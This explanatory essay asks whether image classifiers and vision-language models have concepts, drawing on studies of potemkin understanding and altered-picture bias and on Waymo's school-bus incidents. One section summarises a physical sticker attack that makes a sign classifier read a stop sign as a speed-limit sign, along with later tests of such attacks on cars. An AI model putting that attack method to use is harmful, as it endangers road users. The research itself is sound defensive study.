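If a network agreed with people on every triplet, this would be strong evidence on a prototype or exemplar theory that it had something like their concepts, because on those theories people use the same similarities to classify new objects. The gains from AligNet's training support this view, since better groupings made new classes easier to learn. A theory account would require more than agreement on triplets. A person who hears that a school bus has been turned into a camper will group it with caravans and tents, but a vision network that receives only a photograph of its unchanged outside has no information that would change how it groups the bus.

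A network may have the concepts even if it agrees imperfectly with people. People who disagree about how to group a knife, a table and a candelabra still know what a table is. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that similarity may vary systematically between individuals and cultures. This argument doesn't extend to a network that scored 36% on broad categories, because its groupings were hardly related to those of the majority.

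Networks can learn to associate school buses with children, probably because the two appear in the same photographs. Elissa Aminoff and colleagues found in 2022 that 11 networks represented things that go together, such as bicycles and helmets, as more similar than things that don't. But the formula for the odd-one-out task gives each pair a single similarity score, which is the same in both directions. A high score for children and a school bus doesn't specify that children ride in the bus, that they may step out in front of it, or that an adult is driving.

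## What models that combine images and language can do with a concept

A sentence can convey information that a similarity score doesn't, such as who rides in a school bus and why drivers stop for it. A model trained on text as well as photographs therefore receives much information that an image classifier doesn't. But it could learn to produce such sentences without being able to use the information in them.

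### From captions to answers

In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them online. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. During training, CLIP compares every picture in a batch with every caption. If s(i, j) is the similarity score of picture i and caption j, the probability that they belong together is

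p(caption j | picture i) = e^s(i, j) / sum of e^s(i, k) over all captions k in the batch

Suppose a photograph of a school bus scores 6 with its own caption, 5 with one about a taxi and 2 with one about an ostrich. The right caption then gets a probability of 72%, and training with the cross-entropy loss raises this probability. The model is also trained to pick the right picture for each caption.

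CLIP uses a classifier's formula with captions in place of a fixed list of classes. Anyone can add a class by writing "a photo of a school bus" or "a purple school bus". But CLIP is still trained only to distinguish between the captions in a batch. A batch will rarely contain both "a child in front of a bus" and "a bus in front of a child", so learning to tell them apart does little to reduce the training loss.

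Swapping the names "school bus" and "ostrich" makes no difference to a classifier with numbered classes. It would affect a model trained on captions, because "bus" also occurs in "bus stop" and "school" in "school uniform", and the swap would break these connections. But consistently replacing every word with its own meaningless symbol would change nothing for a model that learns from scratch. So text adds information about how people use words together, while the names themselves remain arbitrary.

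CLIP only scores captions, whereas later vision-language models write answers. In a common design, a vision network turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a language model processes these together with the vectors for the words. The language model has usually learned from a huge amount of text before it receives any pictures. Training then lowers

loss = −ln p(next word | picture, earlier words)

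Given a photograph of a school bus, a model that combines images and language can write that the vehicle takes children to school, which a plain classifier has no way to express. But the model could have learned that fact entirely from text. The photograph only has to prompt the words "school bus", and yellow paint might be enough for that.

### Defining a concept and applying it

Teachers often accept a good definition as evidence that a student has understood a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and tests whether it works for models. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each possible example as right or wrong. A set of questions is a *keystone* if any person who answers all of them correctly must have the correct interpretation.

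Keystones exist because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that every yellow bus is a school bus will probably also define the term wrongly, so a correct definition is evidence that a person doesn't make that mistake. If a model gives the correct definition and still makes the mistake, its definition is no evidence that it can sort buses. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages that Goodfellow and colleagues had compared image classifiers to.

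Researchers asked seven models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. Of their definitions, 94.2% were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when producing an example under certain constraints, and 40% of the time when editing one. When they judged whether something was a genuine example, their failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. Guessing is wrong half the time, so they misjudged about 27.5% of cases.

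In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, answered that the word didn't rhyme. To measure such conflicts, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce examples and judge them in a separate query. GPT-4o's judgments conflicted with its examples about a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, had such conflicts in only 2% of cases, but it still failed more than half of the editing tasks.

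The study by Mancoridis and colleagues has no human comparison group. It gives examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make, but it doesn't measure how many errors people would make overall. Some of the answers counted as correct are also debatable, since experts had to decide which psychological biases appeared in posts from an internet forum.

In a further test, models graded their own answers to new questions, and the failure rate was 0.62 on the same scale. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound. In one of their examples, a model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked the answer as wrong. Many people who know what a cousin is would get confused there too, so the bound depends on the assumption that anyone who understands a concept never makes mistakes when applying it.

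A correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use the concept. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates may not match those of current models. The tasks also involved only text.

### Dogs with five legs

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, ran a comparable test for vision by changing pictures of familiar things so that the usual answer was wrong. They added a leg to pictures of 91 kinds of animal, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed pieces from chessboards. Then they asked the models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

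Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17.05% accuracy across seven kinds of task, and 75.70% of their answers matched what Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%.

One reason may be the training loss. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 captions that mention the number of a dog's legs give it as four. A model that ignores the picture and gives "four" a probability of 0.999 has an average loss of about 0.008 on that word. Counting the legs could lower the loss by at most that much, so training hardly rewards it.

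The models may nevertheless receive the information they need. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of vision encoders, the parts that process the picture, and the classifier got the leg task right in 95.26% of cases. As with the fitted similarity scores, this shows what information the activations contain, but not whether the rest of the model uses it.

Newer models do better but still often give the usual number of parts when a picture shows a different number. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. They tested 14 open models and two closed ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of the errors gave the usual number.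 Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. The best current systems may do better, because the models ran with reasoning switched off in the main tests and the two closed models are not the strongest from their companies. Switching reasoning on for four of the open models raised their accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average.

People got 97.5% of the altered pictures right, but Alzahrani and colleagues calculated that figure from the majority answer of 25 people for each picture. If each person were right only 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right in 98% of cases. The pictures are therefore clear enough for a group to get right, but the gap between one person and one model could be smaller than the gap between the group and the model. In the study by Vo and colleagues, people with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%.

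The source of the models' expectations is also unclear. Alzahrani and colleagues found that the results hardly changed when they replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, and concluded that the bias starts with visual processing. The result shows that a model doesn't need the word to recognise a parrot, but once it has recognised one, its expectation of two legs could still come from text. Vo and colleagues found that words have some influence, since accuracy dropped by two to six points when they added the subject's name to the picture.

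Expecting a dog to have four legs is part of knowing what a dog is. A driver who sees a school bus half hidden by a truck rightly assumes that it has wheels on the far side. The models readily make this kind of inference, but they mistakenly rely on it even when the picture shows something else. In tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, they gave the usual number of parts in about two-thirds of cases when a part was missing, compared with 22% to 36% when the picture had extra parts.

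Someone who learned that a picture might be altered would look again. Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw, but this raised average accuracy by just 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues showed models several pictures of five-legged pumas with the correct answers, but this didn't help, and some reasoning models questioned whether the examples were valid.

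A closer view doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, gave models crops and enlargements of the altered region. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had weak or negative effects on several open models. Without the crops and enlargements, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary pictures to 46.7% on altered ones. The questions first reminded the model of the usual answer, so the test measures how well a model resists a misleading hint more than how well it performs in ordinary use.

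### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also answer correctly without using the concept being tested. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 puzzles based on 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom", in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

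Beger and colleagues gave the puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 and asked for the new grid and the rule in words. The models received the grids either as pictures or as text, with a digit for each colour. The researchers judged by hand whether each rule expressed the intended concept, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or was wrong. The table shows the models' results for text, alongside results from an earlier study of people who saw pictures. The last four columns divide up the correct grids.

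| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

In one puzzle, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colour with the lowest density, which is the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This often works, because the shapes on top hide part of the one below. If a solid rectangle covers 12 cells of a 6-by-6 square, the square has 24 visible cells and a density of 24/36, or 0.67, while the rectangle's density is 1.

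A plus sign could be placed on the square instead. If it is five cells wide and five high, it has nine cells, so its density is 9/25, or 0.36. The square keeps 27 of its 36 cells, so its density is 0.75. The density rule therefore picks the plus sign, which is on top, but the rule is a shortcut, like the one based on yellow paint.

Other rules relied on the arbitrary digits that stood for colours. In a puzzle where the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size and then by the digit for their colour. People saw colours instead of digits, so part of the difference between people and the model may come from how the puzzles were presented to them.

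A small additional test suggests that digits also matter for a later model, GPT-5.2. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in a related set of puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?", leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. The model's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another.

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. But nearly a fifth of the human rules were unclear or missing, so the true difference between people and models is uncertain. If all of these had been unintended, the human figure would be 26%, though that is unlikely. Excluding the unclear cases, 91.1% of the human rules were as intended.

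The rule a model writes may also differ from the process that produced its grid. Beger and colleagues found that rule and grid matched in more than 90% of the cases they examined. This makes the rules useful evidence but doesn't prove that the models followed them, since a model could find the answer one way and then write a rule that fits it.

### Too much credit and too little

When the grids were shown as images instead of digits, o3 got only 29.2% of them right, even when it could run programs to analyse the image. Yet 40.0% of its rules expressed the intended concept. Many of its errors involved the size of the grid or the position of objects, so a score based only on finished grids would underestimate how often it had found the right concept. Scores can also underestimate ability when they depend on the format of the answer. In one of the text tests, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from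 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids in a format they hadn't asked for.

Psychologists who study animals have long had to deal with both kinds of error. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes early experiments in which dogs seemed unable to keep track of a reward after the experimenter hid it in a container and moved the container behind a screen. The dogs failed because the container distracted them, and later tests without this problem suggest that they can track hidden objects. Similarly, language models seemed bad at adding large numbers partly because they receive common groups of digits as single symbols, and they improved greatly when researchers reduced this problem.

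Voudouris and colleagues use Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintentional cues, to illustrate the opposite error of crediting a subject with an ability it lacks. They consider image classifiers a similar case because, they write, these rely mostly on superficial features such as texture. That claim is too strong for newer networks, but they are right that researchers need to rule out other explanations for a model's answers before concluding that it has or lacks a concept.

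The same caution applies to the altered pictures. A model that miscounts the stripes on a small car badge may not have resolved them clearly, so the mistake is weak evidence about its concepts. The pictures of animals with extra legs are better evidence, because the models mostly gave the same wrong number even though the encoder's activations contained the right one.

### Form and meaning

Some philosophers and linguists think that no test score could show that a language model understands "school bus", because its words have no connection to buses. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an influential argument of this kind in 2020. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which connects the form with something outside language that a speaker wants to communicate. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because it receives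 only form.

"Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment in which two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages. After a while it can take one person's place in small talk. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never seen the things the words refer to.

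One reply is that vision-language models receive pictures as well as text. Bender and Koller themselves accept that a system could learn meaning from data that contain more than form. If photographs came down the cable with the messages, the octopus could connect the word "bear" with what bears look like.

Photographs reach a model as numbers, just as text does, so a sceptic can argue that the model has only found patterns across two kinds of data. The same argument would apply to people, whose brains receive only signals from nerves. The numbers in a photograph of a bus also depend on the bus, because light from it reached the camera. Text depends on buses less directly, through people who have seen buses and write about them. It is therefore easy to find a causal connection between buses and the model, but harder to explain what makes an activation inside the model about buses rather than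 about photographs or words.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call this the *vector grounding problem*. Their solution comes from theories of animal minds. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract that opposes this approach, explains it with frogs. If some brain activity in ancestral frogs helped them survive by carrying information about flies, the same activity in today's frogs represents flies. In a model, training takes the place of evolution. An activation represents school buses if it carries information about them and training preserved it for that reason.

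On this view, a text-only model could have the concept of a school bus if its training rewarded answers for being true of the world, for instance through human ratings. But a model trained on pictures could lack the concept if its training rewarded only a match between pictures and words. An activation that survived training because it helps to predict the phrase "school bus" might represent the phrase rather than the vehicle. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because the phrase and the vehicle usually appear together in captioned pictures.

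*Doing without etiological functions* argues that a component's function depends more on present use than on training history. If people use a system to find school buses, and a component contributes by carrying information about them, then carrying that information is its function, even if nobody knows the component exists. Similarly, tiny mineral plates help Roman concrete last in seawater, and they had a function even though the builders didn't know about them. According to the abstract, researchers who look inside models usually want to explain how the models perform their current tasks.

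On this theory, if a city used a network to find school buses and a paint company used an exact copy to find yellow vehicles, the same activation would represent school buses in one copy and yellow vehicles in the other. A defender can accept this odd result, since a school bus also gets a new function, without being altered, when a couple start living in it. But if what an activation represents depends so much on the user, the theory reveals little about what the network itself has learned.

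### Sharing concepts with people

Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis despite his mistake, because he belonged to a community whose experts knew what arthritis is. Patrick Butlin argued in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2023) that some AI systems might acquire concepts similarly. He thinks a model whose only task is to continue text can't represent objects such as buses. But a chatbot may also have tasks that concern the world outside language, such as helping someone catch a bus. It could then share the concepts of the people it talks to, even if it has never perceived the things those concepts refer to.

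It is difficult to say whether a chatbot shares a human concept, because sharing one requires deferring to people who know better. Like Burge's patient, a chatbot can withdraw a claim when corrected, and unlike a plain classifier, it can take into account that the local school has bought white buses. But a model that gives way to every user, right or wrong, isn't deferring to people who know better. The experiments with altered pictures show the opposite problem, because the models often gave the usual number even when told to count only what they saw.

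A defender of Butlin could reply that people resist correction too, and that someone may doubt a picture of a five-legged puma because she knows what pumas are like. This is reasonable, so a better test would use corrections from someone with better information, and check whether the model applies them to new examples as well as repeating them. But most chatbots don't change their weights after a conversation, so a model will usually lose a correction unless it keeps a record of it.

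Cappelen and Dever apply externalism more widely, to the outputs of AI systems in general, including systems that don't hold conversations. In their invented example, a bank's neural network gives a customer called Lucie the number 550, and she asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's weights and calculations, but these don't answer her question. The programmers had trained the network to match the scores that human assessors gave in millions of earlier cases. With different training data, the same initial program could have learned to estimate people's political affiliation.

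Cappelen and Dever explain the meaning of an output by facts outside the system, including its history. They add that existing externalist theories rely too much on features of human speakers, so philosophers must adapt them before applying them to machines. A similar argument would apply to a plain classifier's output. The classifier learned its "school bus" label from photographs that people sorted using their concept of a school bus, so the output could be about school buses even if the network has only learned to detect yellow paint.

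This explains why the classifier is wrong when it labels a yellow taxi a school bus, although it may seem too easy a way to get a concept. If the output meant only "yellow vehicle", it would be correct. Similarly, when a vision-language model is asked how many legs a dog has in a picture that shows five, its answer of "four" can only be false if it is about the dog's legs. Someone who thinks a concept requires inference and understanding as well as reference can accept all this and still deny that either model has the full human concept. An externalist who thinks reference is enough has to accept that a system can have the concept of a school bus and be unable to recognise a white one.

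## Road signs and stopped school buses, where a rule makes the category

A system could recognise every school bus, including white ones, without any information about what drivers must do when one stops, which is a part of the concept that comes from traffic law. Right-of-way signs depend on law even more, because the purpose of a priority, yield or stop sign is to settle officially who goes first. Most countries use a red octagon for "stop", but Japan uses a red triangle that points down, which is close to the shape other countries use for "yield". The Japanese triangle and the American octagon belong to the same category because each, in Searle's terms, counts as an order to stop in its own country.

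The requirement can also change while the sign stays the same. Since 1982, Idaho has let cyclists treat a stop sign as a yield sign. Photographs of an Idaho junction from 1981 and 1983 would show the same stop sign, so a network could not learn about the new law from them.

Signs are easier to sort by appearance than animals or furniture, because traffic authorities choose colours and shapes that drivers can recognise quickly, and manufacturers make every copy to the same pattern. Appearance is therefore a very reliable cue, and a network can sort signs very well without information about the rules behind them.

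### From seeing a sign to stopping

A driver who stops correctly has to get five things right.

| Step | Stop sign | School bus |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the object | There is a sign at the junction | There is a school bus ahead |
| Reading its state | It is a stop sign, not a speed limit | Its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out |
| Knowing the rule | Drivers must stop and give way | Drivers must stop and stay stopped |
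| Judging whether the rule applies here | The sign faces this road, and no police officer is waving traffic through | No barrier separates the bus from this lane |
| Acting | Brake, then go when the way is clear | Brake, then wait until the signals end |

An ordinary sign never changes, so a driver only has to recognize which sign it is. With a traffic light or a school bus, the driver also has to see what the signals show at that moment.

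Whether a sign's rule applies often depends on things some distance from the sign. At many German junctions, a priority or yield sign hangs on the same pole as traffic lights. The sign applies only when the lights are off, and a police officer directing traffic overrides both. A close-up of the sign therefore doesn't show whether it applies.

The five steps describe what a driver or a machine has to get right, but engineers need not build a separate part for each. A single network could learn to steer and brake directly from camera images. This makes failures hard to diagnose from the outside. One car may drive on because its software missed the stop sign, and another because it classed the sign as scrap metal on its way to a dump. A witness would see the same thing in both cases.

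### What the German benchmark tests

The best-known test of sign recognition, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, covers only a small part of this. Johannes Stallkamp and colleagues built it from more than 50,000 pictures of signs in 43 classes, cut from video of German roads. Their *Man vs. computer* (2012) compared the entries in a contest with people's answers. People got 98.84% of the test pictures right on average, and the best individual got 99.22%. The winning entry, which combined the outputs of several convolutional networks, got 99.46%. On 12,630 test pictures, that is about 68 mistakes, compared with about 147 for the average person.

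More than a decade ago, networks were slightly better than people at identifying which road sign a picture shows. The pictures had already been cropped around the signs, so the score is little evidence of how well networks find signs in a larger scene. The network outputs a class number, such as 14 for a stop sign, and neither the pictures nor the numbers contain any information about who has to give way. As with "school bus" and "ostrich", swapping the names "stop" and "priority road" would not affect training, even though drivers must wait at a stop sign and may go first at a priority sign.

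The people in the comparison presumably knew what most of the signs require, but they had no chance to use this knowledge in the test. Neither their score nor the networks' score measures it.

### A stop sign with stickers

High accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't guarantee that a network will classify a sign correctly after someone has tampered with it. Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues tested this in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). Their main network sorted American signs into 17 classes and labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly. They computed a pattern of black and white stickers designed to make the network label a stop sign as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. They used views of the sign from different distances and angles so that the pattern would keep working as a car approached, and they confined the stickers to a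 few rectangles that could pass for vandalism.

Eykholt and colleagues then put the stickers on a real stop sign. The network labelled it a speed limit sign in every photograph taken from up to 40 feet (12 metres) away, and in 84.8% of the frames they tested from a video shot in a moving car. A person sees a stop sign with stickers on it. The stickers work through the same kind of sensitivity as the much smaller changes that make a network label a school bus an "ostrich", but here the error persists when the changes are printed, seen in daylight and viewed from different positions.

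The network in this experiment only labelled pictures and did not control a car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on the sign recognition systems of cars on sale. Some attacks worked every time against one function of one system, but they often failed against others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. Wang and colleagues think one major reason is that many commercial systems, once they detect a sign, keep it in memory until the car has passed its location.

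Memory can help a lot even if the network reads each frame no better. Suppose the stickers fool a network in 84.8% of frames, independently of each other, and a single correct frame is enough to store the stop sign. The chance that the stickers work in ten frames in a row is

0.848^10 = 0.19

The system would then catch the sign about four times out of five. In practice, frames from a single approach to a sign resemble each other and tend to fail together, so the benefit would be smaller. Memory can also do harm. If someone puts up a fake sign, a system that stores signs after one detection will store it after a single mistake.

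### Traffic lights on a lorry

A system can also correctly recognise a signal that has no force. In 2021 a Tesla driver filmed his car's screen while following a lorry carrying unlit traffic lights. The screen showed one traffic light after another on the road ahead. The system had detected real traffic lights, but it was wrong to show them as part of the road, because lights on the back of a lorry don't control anyone's right of way. The video shows only what the screen displayed, not what the car would have done if the lights had been red.

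A person who sees traffic lights on the back of a lorry can tell that they are cargo, even if she has never seen a lorry carrying them, because she knows that an authority has to install a light at a junction before it governs the traffic there. For the same reason, she would know that a stop sign on a workbench doesn't apply to traffic. A network could learn to ignore lights on lorries from enough examples. It might then need more examples to ignore lights in a shop window or on a billboard, because the photographs don't show why none of these lights control traffic.

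### When a school bus becomes a stop signal

A school bus carries its own stop sign, and its driver controls when the requirement to stop applies. All 50 US states require vehicles to stop for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cited by CBS News in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In Texas, Section 545.066 of the Transportation Code requires drivers from both directions to wait until the bus moves, its driver waves them on or its signals are turned off. Drivers on the other side of a physically divided road don't have to stop, but a left-turn lane in the middle doesn't count as a division.

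A self-driving car therefore can't choose the right action from the label "school bus" alone. Other drivers may be free to pass a bus at the kerb at 7:54 and all be required to stop for it at 7:55.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and some of its cars have broken these laws. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and back along its whole left side, passing children who were getting off and then the extended stop arm.

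Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible from the angle at which the car approached, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* If so, the car failed to detect the bus's state. This explains the start of the manoeuvre better than the end, when the car drove past the side of the bus that had the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

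### Waymo's account of the defect

On 10 December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. It described the defect in a mandatory filing to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off while the school bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

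On this account, the cars detected the bus and began to act correctly, but then applied the wrong rule. Drivers should normally clear the way for a bus that needs to move, but a bus with its stop arm out is not waiting for them to do so. Waymo says its new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped.

The fault could also lie in the system's knowledge of the rule, if the old software contained no firm requirement to stay stopped. The recall report doesn't describe the software in enough detail to decide between these readings, and it doesn't specify which parts of the system are neural networks. Even a system that understood why school buses stop could have made this mistake, just as a driver who understands school buses could move off if she wrongly believed that this one was about to pull out.

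Waymo knew of 12 traffic tickets that it attributed to this behaviour, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that film passing cars, had counted 19 incidents by late November. The district's count may be higher because not every incident leads to a ticket and Waymo counted only the tickets it traced to this one defect, so some of the incidents may have had another cause. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo, Tanya Topka of NHTSA (2025) asked whether the company had stopped driving at the times when children get on and off, as the district had requested.

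Waymo installed the corrected software between 5 and 17 November. The district reported that five of its incidents happened that month, after Waymo had announced an update, according to CNA's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*. Because Waymo updated the cars gradually, some of those five may have involved cars that still had the old software.

This explanation can't account for an incident on 1 December if, as Waymo reported, every car had the correction by then. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said a Waymo car passed the bus while students were boarding, after the bus had stood with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*, 2025). Waymo replied that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, and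 that its records showed them proceeding cautiously when nobody was present. In one of the first 19 incidents, however, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### The stop of 12 January 2026

The most detailed official account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which covers a later incident in Austin. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but doesn't regulate vehicles. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus heading west stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each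 direction and a left-turn lane, with no barrier, so drivers in both directions had to stop. The table follows the order of events in the NTSB's account.

| Event | Step | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An empty Waymo car coming the other way is the first vehicle to stop for the bus | Acting, correctly | Whether its software had already read the signals or stopped as a precaution |
| Three cars pass the bus in the lane beside it | Acting, wrongly | Why their drivers didn't stop |
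| The Waymo car sends a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" | Reading the state | What triggered the question, and how uncertain the software was |
| A fourth car passes, in the lane beside the Waymo car | Acting, wrongly | Why its driver didn't stop |
| The remote worker, in Novi, Michigan, answers "No" | Reading the state, wrongly | What the worker could see, and whether "No" referred to the bus or to its signals |
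| The Waymo car drives past the bus while the stop arms are still out | Acting, wrongly | How much the answer contributed |
| The car behind it does the same | Acting, wrongly | Whether its driver was following the Waymo car's lead |

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

The question is some evidence about the third step, knowing the rule. A school bus's active signals matter to a car mainly because drivers have to stop for them, so the system's designers had evidently built in some connection between the signals and stopping. The simplest reading of the events is that the car would have waited if the worker had answered "yes", which would make the worker's misreading of the bus's state the decisive mistake. But the NTSB has so far given only a sequence of events, not a cause. The software may have had its own estimate of whether the signals were active, and the car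 may have moved off partly for another reason, such as the one in the recall report.

A Reuters story published by CNA reports that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB says only that three other cars had passed by the time the car sent it. If Reuters is right, the software used other drivers' behaviour to judge the state of the bus. That would usually be sensible, because most drivers stop when the lights are flashing, but this time their behaviour was misleading.

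The other drivers also show how little one can conclude about concepts from a car passing a school bus. Five other vehicles passed this bus, presumably driven by people who knew what a school bus was. Some may not have noticed the lights. The driver beside the Waymo might have thought that the width of the street exempted oncoming traffic, but this can't explain the three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus. Others may have known the rule and broken it because they were in a hurry. Anyone who takes the Waymo car's behaviour as proof that its networks lacked the concept of a school bus would have to explain why the same behaviour doesn't prove that the drivers lacked it too.

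In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that its cars can reject suggestions from remote workers, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Markey had asked seven companies about such workers, and all of them claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the NTSB's investigation casts doubt on this claim. The doubt is reasonable, because the car in this incident moved off after a worker gave it a wrong answer. A car can reject bad advice only if it has better information of its own, and this car had just asked for help with what the worker got wrong.

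### The recall query

By 23 January 2026, when the NTSB opened its investigation, the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses (Education Week, 2026). *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (Talk1370, 2026) reports that the agency later began looking into another incident, from 25 March.

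On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo completed its software update in November 2025, and that the agency wants to determine what caused them. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

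Without the total, it is hard to tell how much the update helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the incident of 25 March came about 18 weeks after that. If there were 9 incidents in the first period and 12 in the second, 57% would have come after the update, even though the weekly rate had fallen by a third. The number of cars and the miles they drove may also have changed. Still, an update that removed the only cause would have left no incidents. Either the update didn't fully correct the defect that Waymo described, or at least some of the later incidents had a different cause.

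The stop of 12 January may have had a different cause, because the recall report doesn't mention wrong answers from remote workers. Difficulty in reading the lights is another possible cause. In Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said it had worked with the school district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that its engineers thought the cars' reading of signals could improve, but not that misreading them had caused any particular incident.

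In response to the recall query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If so, that is encouraging, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the incident and issue a ticket. The NTSB's preliminary report does not give a probable cause for the January incident. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimated a wait of 12 to 24 months for a final report.
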